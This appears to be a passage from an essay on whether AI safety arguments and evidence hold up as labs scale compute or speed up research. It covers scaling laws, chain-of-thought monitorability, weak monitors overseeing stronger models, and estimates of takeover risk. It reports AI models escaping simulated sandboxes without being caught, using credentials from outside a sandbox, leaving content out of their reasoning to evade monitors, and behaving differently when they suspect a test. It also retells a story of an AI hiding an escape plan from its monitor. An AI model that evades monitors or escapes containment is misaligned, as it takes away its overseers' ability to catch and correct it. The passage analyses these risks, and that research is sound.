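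Another conclusion is that AI will be selfish and hungry for power. *The Selfish Machine* argues that aliens that evolved by natural selection will probably share some of our vices, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. This reasoning applies to AI only if AI systems compete to survive and reproduce, which ordinary training doesn't require. The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on AI being power-hungry, since an AI with no desire for power might still want the Earth's resources for some other purpose.

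Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because developers can deliberately shape training. He imagines people breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction. He thinks this would quite likely work across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the programme going.

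Breeding, like training but unlike natural selection, involves someone who deliberately chooses the environment and what to reward. It also has a fairly good record. *Selective breeding* notes that dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders got these results without understanding a dog's brain, so an opaque process can produce quite predictable temperaments. This counts against any version of the danger argument that infers bad goals directly from opacity.

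A defender of the book can answer that selection controls only what the selector checks. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and natural selection never tested how tigers look to humans. Breeders also start with an animal whose character they largely know, while a neural network starts as random numbers and could become something much stranger than an unusual dog. In this respect, training differs from breeding more than Christiano's comparison suggests, though developers can also give a network far more examples of the behaviour they want than any breeder could give a dog.

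Breeding provides less evidence about superintelligence itself. *Selective breeding* suggests that a superintelligent dog that loves people might replace us with better owners. In terms of the transport formula, breeding supplies results only for animals that are weaker than their breeders in every way that matters. Christiano's forecast goes well beyond that evidence, and even he expects a breakdown somewhere. A breeder who makes a mistake can also try again with the next litter. So the breeding comparison weakens the premise about underdetermined goals, mainly within the range that developers can test, but it does not weaken the premise that there is no second try.

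Gradient descent also has quirks that neither comparison would lead us to expect. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its character broadly. People don't typically change their whole personality after a few recent rewards. *Selective breeding* therefore ends by warning against arguing too much over analogies, including its own, because none of them can replace experiments on how AI systems behave.

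## More compute with the same architecture

A lab that keeps its network design and only uses more computing power has the best claim to be using current techniques. If the danger argument or a safety record carries over to any future system, it should carry over to a larger version of the current one. In practice, some properties carry over from small models to large ones very precisely, while others change enough to surprise the people who train them.

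### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute at use

"More compute" can mean more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or more work each time someone runs the model, and these have different effects.

In pretraining, it means a bigger network, more text or both. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. With N weights and D tokens, the total is

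C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, extra compute allows more attempts at more tasks. If a lab uses a hundred times more compute at this stage, the architecture stays the same, but the scoring rule shapes the model much more, including by rewarding any tricks that the scorer doesn't detect. This probably affects the model's goals more than a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would.

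A lab can also use more compute when it runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies and combining their work. This takes far less compute than training. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A thousand such chains take about one five-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A lab can therefore multiply the compute it uses to run a model by a thousand in an afternoon, but would need years and new data centres to do the same for training.

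### What developers can predict

Pretraining follows a simple rule. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As compute C grows, the loss falls along a curve of the form

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate a and b from a series of small training runs.

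If b is 0.05, multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, roughly a million times. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, but it falls steadily. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting such a curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

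Many training settings also carry over if engineers scale them correctly. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In an ordinary setup, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider, and searching for it on a full-sized model would take too much compute. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues solved this problem with a scheme called maximal update parametrization, which they applied to large models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

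A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from n units in the layer before. One update changes each of its n incoming weights by about η, the learning rate, and these changes mostly push the sum in the same direction, so the sum moves by about nη. The scheme keeps nη constant so that an update has the same effect at any width, which means η must shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the best rate for a network 256 units wide is 0.008, the hidden layers of a network 4,096 units wide should use 0.0005. The scheme also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer.

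Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. Settings that guard against overfitting, such as dropout, did not transfer in the same way.

Reinforcement learning has a shorter record. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that as compute increases, success rates follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. They could predict a run's success rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours by fitting a curve to the early part of the run. But different recipes had different ceilings, so a curve fitted to one recipe predicts another poorly.

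### From loss to behaviour

None of this lets developers predict what a larger model will do. Loss is an average over all text, and an important behaviour can depend on very little of it. Suppose one token in a million determines whether a model reveals a plan or hides it. Even a large change of 2 in the loss on those tokens would change the average by only 0.000002, too little to notice on the curve.

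Small improvements in accuracy can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, it will complete a task of 100 such steps 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the task 37% of the time. That four-point gain makes a useless model fairly useful, and makes it dangerous if the task is breaking into a computer.

Trends in behaviour can reverse as well. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a task in which models judged whether a bet had been wise, given a misleading outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they judged the decision by its result. Extrapolating from them would have suggested that GPT-4 would do even worse, but it got nearly everything right.

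Goals are even harder to predict from a scaling law, because two models could have exactly the same loss and differ only in what they would do with a real chance to take over. So even a completely reliable scaling law may support neither the danger argument nor a reassurance argument.

### Whether larger models fail more consistently

The danger argument expects a capable AI to pursue a wrong goal steadily. But an AI could also fail erratically, like a machine that breaks down in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

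error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence here means the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

This measure needs careful interpretation because a larger model can score as more incoherent even when its error and variance are both lower. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, its incoherence is 60%, although its total error is a quarter of the small model's.

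To isolate the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3, a family of open models that share an architecture and go up to 32 billion weights. They sorted questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Bigger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The comparison doesn't fully isolate size, because Qwen's developers trained the smaller models partly to imitate larger ones.

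In a more controlled toy experiment, transformers of several sizes were trained to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, scaling up weakens the danger argument somewhat, but that inference is uncertain for two reasons. First, a task at the limit of today's models may be easy for a superintelligence. The relevant result would then be the one for easy questions, which suggests that larger models are more coherent. Second, the tasks had clear correct answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about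 a model that faithfully learns a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the objective could come to dominate as the other kinds shrink.

The researchers found that a model's errors were considerably more incoherent when it happened to reason for longer than usual on a given question, or when a coding agent happened to take more actions. But when they deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of incoherence without causing it.

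Parallel compute had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original value, while the bias stayed the same. If the larger model in the invented example averaged 32 answers, its variance would fall from 0.06 to about 0.002 and its incoherence from 60% to under 5%, so nearly all the remaining error would be consistent. If a model leans towards a wrong goal, averaging more copies' answers would therefore make it pursue that goal more reliably. Averaging works less well for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

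### Reasoning that people cannot read

Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions. The chain of thought is also the biggest exception to the premise that training is opaque, since people can read it to follow some of the model's reasoning without understanding its weights.

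Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought is fragile. The opportunity exists partly because transformers pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation a model can do in a row before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. As models learn to do more within a single pass, they need to write down less of their reasoning.

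Researchers measure this ability by having models answer questions without writing out their reasoning. They then estimate a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for questions the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes. It also found that the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

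Ordinary pretraining appears to drive much of this growth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the pretraining loss. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this correlation and urged every leading lab to publish the relationship for its own models.

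This behaviour makes models harder to oversee, and developers may be able to forecast it from a scaling law, since loss falls predictably with compute. A lab could lose a good deal of readable reasoning just by training the same kind of network for longer. A correlation between models doesn't prove this, because models with lower perplexity differ in other ways too, but the mechanism is plausible.

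A forecast based only on dates has already failed. The Think Fast forecast, which used data up to April 2026, was that the no-CoT time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the Think Fast task suite. If the horizon had kept doubling yearly from three minutes, it would have taken between two and four years to reach 15 to 40 minutes.

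However, Astra is a poor example of the effect of compute alone. Draganover notes that it is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers more than once. That would let it do more steps before writing anything. OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of Astra's jump came from its design and how much from scale.

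The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models harder to monitor. A model could learn to control what it writes and leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this control increased with model size in two families of open models, though by diminishing amounts, and fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Wang and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often makes reasoning easier to monitor, but that this depends heavily on the data. So the amount of reinforcement learning probably matters less than what the lab trains on.

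In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer could let a smaller model reason for longer until it matched a larger one, which would make the system easier to monitor but use more compute each time someone runs it. If two labs reached the same level of ability with the same architecture, one through pretraining and the other through longer reasoning, the second would have the stronger case that it could catch misbehaviour.

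### Monitoring stronger models

Developers can also give monitors more compute. Guan and colleagues let a weak monitor think longer about a stronger agent's behaviour, and it caught more. The gain was larger when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, so if that chain becomes less informative, giving monitors more compute will help less.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. It estimates that an overseer rated 400 points below the AI would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in a game of social deception, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. Because the outcome depends on the gap and not on the AI's ability alone, oversight may hold up if a lab uses its extra compute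 to strengthen both sides, but that compute would not make human overseers more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested recent models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

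Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they do this without instructions. Many of these figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

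AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT did so in 32%.

The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a company that had measured this monitor's performance on earlier models would have badly overestimated its performance on Mythos 5.2.

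### Test awareness and comparisons between releases

A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one AISI alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If all the runs count, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and 40 clean runs only make rates above roughly 7% unlikely. In terms of the transport formula, the developer has plenty of data on the model's behaviour when it is suspicious and little on its behaviour when it isn't, which matters more once the model is in use. The problem is less serious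 if suspicion doesn't change what the model does, and worse if the model also has suspicions that it doesn't write down.

Some evidence suggests that size alone increases this awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 open models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. The pattern became clearer with size, following a power law. This shows that larger models carry more information about whether they are in a test, but not that they act on it.

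Most of the other evidence about test awareness comes from comparing one release with the next, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of compute. Companies also change the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks, the safety training and sometimes the architecture between releases, and any of these changes could explain a difference in behavior.

A newer, more capable model doesn't always behave worse, either. In November 2026, the news site Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A simple extrapolation from weaker models to stronger ones would not have predicted this drop.

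Some of the improvement might reflect better test awareness, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The result is also compatible with AISI's 45%, because Anthropic measured how often the model crosses a boundary on its own initiative, while AISI measured how often it avoids getting caught when told to cross one. A model can become better behaved and more capable of evasion at the same time. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had described much the same combination in September, after the release of Astra.

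### The story of Sable

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which the compute used to run an AI is decisive. A company, DeepAI, has built an AI named Sable with a new "parallel scaling technique" that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. To find out exactly how ability grows with the number of chips, DeepAI sets Sable to work on hard mathematics problems using all of its chips at once.

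As precautions, DeepAI has told Sable not to try to improve itself and has set a smaller AI to monitor its thoughts. But the run is long and favours thoughts that come as close as possible to the forbidden ones, until Sable is planning its escape in a different idiom that the monitor doesn't recognise. Sable has the same architecture as in earlier tests and starts the run with the same weights. If such a thing could happen, no small-scale safety test would be enough to clear the same model at a large scale.

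The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten calls the scaling technique a deus ex machina. He did not think anything like it existed when he wrote the review in 2025, though he didn't find it especially implausible. He objects that it turns a world where many AIs improve over several years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, he says, this is their main disagreement with more moderate people, and they should have defended that view at length.

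In a footnote to *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris makes a narrower objection. He accepts that a technique like this could produce rapid gains, but thinks developers would probably try it with gradually increasing numbers of chips, if only because that is how engineers get things to work.

A commenter on his post doubts both parts of this. He recalls, though he isn't certain, that OpenAI once left an exploratory version of its game-playing system OpenAI Five running for a week with little supervision and found it had become surprisingly good. He also questions whether gradual steps would help. Suppose DeepAI runs Sable on 200 chips, then 2,000, then 20,000, then 200,000, and the worrying behaviour starts at 40,000. The last step would skip the range in which Sable misbehaves but can't yet hide it. One might answer that real labs only double the number each time, but the commenter asks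 how confident anyone is that doubling is gradual enough.

Suppose an AI starts to misbehave at m chips and becomes able to hide this from the lab at h chips. The lab sees the problem only if it runs a test between m and h chips. If it multiplies the number of chips by s at each step, it can be sure of running such a test only when h/m is at least s.

If the lab starts at 200 chips and doubles the number for each test, it eventually tests at 25,600 and then at 51,200. If Sable starts to misbehave at 40,000 chips but can't hide it until 60,000, the lab catches the misbehavior in the test at 51,200. But if Sable can hide it starting at 50,000, the lab sees nothing. Nobody knows how large h/m, the ratio of the hiding threshold to the misbehavior threshold, would be for a real system.

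Smaller steps would help, and they are practical when scaling the compute used to run a model. Going from 200 chips to 200,000 in steps of 10% takes 73 tests of a model that already exists. A lab could not do the same with training compute, because every step would mean training another large model. Shlegeris's gradual approach therefore suits the kind of scaling in the story better than pretraining.

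But taking smaller steps won't be enough if the AI learns to hide misbehaviour before it has any reason to misbehave. This is a realistic worry because models already suspect that they are being tested, long before they could gain anything by deceiving their developers. However, AISI's monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes, which suggests that models can't yet hide everything they can attempt.

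The people watching would also have to recognise what they saw. The commenter imagines an engineer who only checks that the chips are busy, notices that Sable has changed its internal language, and welcomes this as a gain in efficiency. Shlegeris largely agrees. He thinks even gradual scaling would probably have gone badly for humanity if the company was as incautious as he expects, because testing in small steps only helps if the company will stop when a test goes wrong.

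## The same method developed at higher speed

A lab could also keep the same method and work faster. This is about the mildest change a lab can make, judged by the premises of the danger argument, because a network developed in a week can be identical to one developed over ten years. But people would have only a week, instead of ten years, to learn from the earlier versions.

### Faster models, shorter training runs and faster research

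"Speed" can refer to several largely unrelated changes. One is that the model runs faster, producing more tokens per second, usually because of better chips or more efficient software. Its weights stay the same, so it does the same things sooner. This mostly affects supervision. A model that works at 40 times human speed does 320 hours of human work in an eight-hour day, or eight ordinary working weeks. A manager who checks on it every evening has as much work to review as one who checks on a human employee every eight weeks.

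A training run gets shorter when a lab spreads the same calculations over more chips. Roughly,

training time = C / (n × v)

where C is the compute, n is the number of chips and v is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. If v is 4 × 10¹⁴, then 16,000 chips need about 69 days for the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used on Llama 3.1 405B, while 160,000 chips need about a week. The two runs would not produce exactly the same network, since engineers with more chips tend to process more text between updates, but the architecture and the objective would be the same. The lab mostly loses time to examine the half-trained model and decide whether to carry on.

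Research speed is how much AI progress a lab or the whole field makes per calendar year. It matters most for whether safety arguments carry over, because it determines how soon the next system arrives. A faster model may not increase research speed, because researchers may be waiting for something else, such as chips to become available.

In the purest case, a lab runs the same experiments in the same order, gets the same results and trains the same final model on the same objective, all in less time. If training was opaque and left the model's goals underdetermined at the old speed, the same is true at the new one. So the danger argument transfers in full, as does everything the lab learned from its experiments.

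No real lab could speed up in exactly this way, because experiments use compute. To do ten years' worth of experiments in one year, a lab would need about ten times as many chips. If it sped up by using fast-thinking AI researchers without adding chips, it would do far more thinking per experiment, which is already a small change of method.

The slow parts also limit the total gain. The Chinese technology site Huxiu applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to AI research:

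overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/k)

Here q is the share of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of the work 1,000 times faster and the other 10% still waits for chips or people, research overall speeds up slightly less than tenfold. With the same k, a 500-fold speed-up would require that only about 0.1% of the work stay at the old pace. So a very large speed-up is possible only if AI systems also find ways to avoid most of the slow steps, including slow experiments.

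### Work that takes calendar time

If research ran 1,000 times as fast, ten years of research at the old pace would take 3.65 days. A lab's 30-day trial of a new system with real customers would end after the equivalent of 82 years of further research. Even if the results were accurate, they would describe a system that the lab had since replaced many times.

If research runs s times as fast, a check that takes d days spans s × d days of research at the old pace. Outside checks can take months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. Readers learned this 113 days after 15 July.

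The table gives the amount of research, measured at the old pace, that takes place during each process.

| Process | Calendar time | Research at 2× | Research at 10× | Research at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer trial | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months | 82 years |
| METR's review | 113 days | 7 months | 3 years | 309 years |
| A law that takes two years to pass | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |

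A lab can speed up some checks along with development. Automatic tests run as fast as the chips allow, and AI reviewers could read a risk report in minutes. But if a fault only appears after customers have relied on a product for six months, the lab must either predict it or wait six months to find it.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the pace of AI progress in 2021, Yudkowsky distinguished technology time from bureaucratic time. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the wait, so designing it in an hour would hardly help patients. By the same reasoning, faster AI research doesn't make regulators work faster.

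Christiano expected merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, so the world would already be in upheaval, and probably alarmed, when incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some precursor but doubted it would exist for long. The first nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction came an hour after one that almost could. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean might come only two hours before one that can hide everything.

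These gaps last less time when research is faster. If it takes a year at the old pace to get from an AI whose misbehaviour people can see to one that can hide it, it takes less than nine hours at 1,000 times that pace. The gap in ability is the same, and a lab that tested continuously might still catch the problem, but there would be no time for a public debate about it.

Faster development matters only to the extent that people would have used the lost time well, and Yudkowsky thought they would use it poorly. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, when rich countries stopped scrambling to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If governments would waste ten years of warning, losing those years makes little difference. Speed is a bigger concern for anyone who, like Shlegeris, expects people to learn from early accidents.

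A law could restore some of the calendar time lost to faster development. Huxiu reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a mandatory cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. The company could still use the previous model during that time. If that model already speeds research up tenfold, the company could do as much research in a 90-day pause as it once did in 900 days. The rule would work best if it came into force before models sped research up that much.

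### Habryka's thousandfold speed-up

In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he thinks that letting anything remotely close to current AI systems automate AI development at 1,000 times human speed is extremely unlikely to produce a system aligned with humanity. At the very least, he says, someone has to step in and stop the feedback loop.

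His scenario changes more than the speed, because AI systems also do the research, and they do so much of it that the final system is vastly more capable than any that people have tested. We can isolate the effect of speed by imagining the same AI systems doing the same thousand years of research over a thousand calendar years. Habryka would probably be more hopeful about that. He finds it plausible that people with plenty of AI help could gradually develop strongly superhuman AI without everything going badly, perhaps within single-digit years, though he considers it an insane risk to take. He thinks they would be very unlikely to manage it very quickly. So his claim is partly about today's methods and partly about removing the time in which people could correct them.

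He also expects that if AI systems at roughly human level were on our side, they would quickly agree among themselves not to build anything much smarter. If he is right, the thousandfold scenario would come about only if those systems were already misaligned or if somebody overruled them.

A commenter who disagreed with Habryka put the risk of AI takeover at maybe 50% if development proceeds at its default rate and companies spend about 5% of their effort on well-chosen alignment work. The commenter suspected that capability research depends more on compute than alignment research does. If so, fast-thinking AIs would have a good deal of time to work on alignment between capability gains, provided the first such AIs were aligned and wise.

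Habryka remarked that calendar time and the AIs' subjective time diverge, and that it is confusing which to care about. It probably depends on the task. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person has a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. It can use that time to check proofs or look for flaws in a safety argument, but it still has to wait a calendar year to learn how a model behaves after a year with customers. So the dispute is partly about how much of alignment is work that faster thinking can speed up.

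The two were closer on what should happen. Both estimated around a 25% chance that a leading developer has more than a year to spare. Asked for a realistic story with a good ending, the commenter described the US government and the leading companies gaining about two years. In that time, the government and companies keep AI systems at the level of top human experts under tight control, use them to find ways of making AI more trustworthy, and only then put them in charge of aligning their successors. Habryka replied that this already amounted to coordinating not to build superintelligence for quite a while.

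### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argued in the comments on *The title is reasonable* that huge amounts of AI labour will probably be available before anyone builds superintelligence. Another commenter doubted that people could get so much alignment work out of AI systems without slowing development first. Greenblatt admitted that he had not analysed the question properly and improvised a rough model of whether alignment research could keep up.

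He assumed that an AI company always spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of a takeover, on top of any safety work that pays for itself, and never slows down for long. At some point, its AI is capable enough that people hand all safety research over to it, including the alignment of later systems. The plan can fail because the AI isn't trustworthy at this handoff, or because a trustworthy AI can't keep its successors aligned.

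For the period before the handoff, he supposed that such an AI arrives in late 2030. A year earlier there is an AI that codes better than any person, and a year before that there is one that triples the labour going into AI research. He guessed that safety research would run on average 2.5 times as fast between the first two of these milestones and 4 times as fast between the last two. Together with three years at ordinary speed, this gives

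3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 years

of safety research in about five calendar years.

He then asked whether the AI would be scheming, which means secretly working against its developers while pretending to cooperate. He thought this about 40% likely by default. With the 5% budget, he guessed the risk would fall to about 25% if companies spent it as he expects them to, and to 15% if they spent it well. An AI that isn't scheming might still have poor judgment or do bad work on questions where nobody can easily check the answer. He put the chance of such failures at 60% with the expected spending and 20% with good spending.

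With the expected spending, the chance of a successful handoff is therefore 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%, which matches his overall figure of about 70% doom. With good spending, it is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which leaves a 32% risk. He wrote down 25%, but he was not aiming for precision. He later added a correction saying that the 60% chance of failure implied by the 0.40 was too pessimistic and that he didn't know what he thought overall. If that chance were 40%, the 70% would fall to 55%. He also noted that companies might avoid disaster through plans that don't involve a handoff.

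Speed matters most after the handoff. Greenblatt guessed that the AI systems would need 20 serial years of work, with more than 100,000 of them working in parallel, to find a way of aligning AI that keeps working as AI gets smarter. Serial years come one after another, so a lab can't replace them by running more copies. If each AI works at 40 times human speed, the calendar time is

20 / 40 = 0.5 years.

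Meanwhile the company uses the other 95% of its resources to make AI more capable. Greenblatt measured gains in capability in standard deviations (SD), roughly as one might compare the abilities of people in a profession. He assumed that AI takes over unless the alignment work is finished before AI becomes 3 SD more capable than it was at the handoff. He thought it about 65% likely that capabilities would advance that far within half a year, so at this stage of the calculation the alignment work usually isn't finished in time.

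But the AI systems doing the alignment work also improve along the way. He guessed that they would work about 3 times as fast at +1 SD and about 10 times as fast at +2 SD. Suppose that capability rises steadily, so that each level lasts a third of the time. If both multiples are relative to the starting speed, the average speed is

40 × (1 + 3 + 10) / 3 ≈ 187 times human speed,

and 20 serial years take about 0.11 calendar years, or 39 days. Greenblatt's own figure was about 0.05 years, or 18 days, which fits better if the tenfold gain comes on top of the threefold one. On either reading, alignment wins unless capabilities race through all 3 SD in a matter of weeks. He put the chance that things go fine after a good handoff at maybe 80%.

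Multiplying the chances of success for the two stages gives a 24% chance of the whole plan working with the spending he expects, and about 60% with good spending if we use his 25% risk of failure for the first stage. Most of the risk comes before the handoff, when research is only a few times faster than it used to be. In this model, how companies spend their safety budget matters more than whether AI later works at 40 or 400 times human speed.

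### Objections to the estimate

Greenblatt first gave the example of a million AIs that each spend 100 years on alignment. The commenter who doubted him noticed that the model used a tenth as many AIs and a fifth as many years, which reduces the total from 100 million years of labour to 2 million. Greenblatt answered that the first figure illustrated a situation so different from today's that "current techniques" would no longer describe it, while the second was closer to his best guess at the labour needed to remove most of the risk. He added that factors of 5 and 10 were within his margin of error. The commenter still disagreed with the estimate but found the lower number much less incredible.

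A factor of 50 in total labour may overstate the difference, because a thousand research groups working in parallel will often find the same things. If n workers achieve only n^0.4 times as much as one, which is a fairly strong penalty for duplication, then ten times as many AIs achieve about 2.5 times as much, and the gap shrinks from 50 to about 12.5. The factor of five in serial time remains. At 40 times human speed, 20 serial years take six months, but 100 take two and a half calendar years, and few people expect an AI company to wait that long voluntarily.

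Other commenters questioned whether alignment research should be harder than capability research. They argued that capability research at that stage will also involve questions whose answers are hard to check, so an AI that does it well should be fairly good at alignment research too. Greenblatt replied that capability researchers get better feedback, whereas someone studying scheming in a smarter AI, for instance, is studying something that tries to avoid detection. The reply was that much alignment research doesn't need a real schemer, since researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and practise on it.

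One commenter pointed out that progress on capabilities and progress on alignment are probably correlated. If capabilities advance slowly because extra research effort achieves little, extra effort on alignment may achieve little as well. The model treats the amount of alignment work needed as fixed, so it includes some worlds in which capabilities advance slowly and alignment is easy, and others in which capabilities advance quickly and alignment is hard. Greenblatt mostly agreed that the correlation exists and said he had left it out.

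Soares has a more basic doubt, which is whether lots of weak labour adds up to a solution to alignment. He also doubts that identifying problems will enable people to fix them, and that people can tell when this research is on the right track. If he is right, the factor of 50 hardly matters, because neither 2 million nor 100 million years of such work would be enough. Greenblatt, however, only wants the first AI systems to align a slightly more capable generation, which then does the same for the next. This is a smaller task than solving the whole problem, but the plan fails if any generation approves a successor that only seems aligned.

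Soares said these doubts were not his main ones. He puts more weight on the lack of a second try, and he thinks real companies are much less careful than such plans assume. People once told Yudkowsky that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet, but companies now train AI on servers connected to the internet. Greenblatt agrees that incompetence could easily ruin the plan, which is partly why his figures for expected and ideal spending differ so much.

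### How fast research is moving

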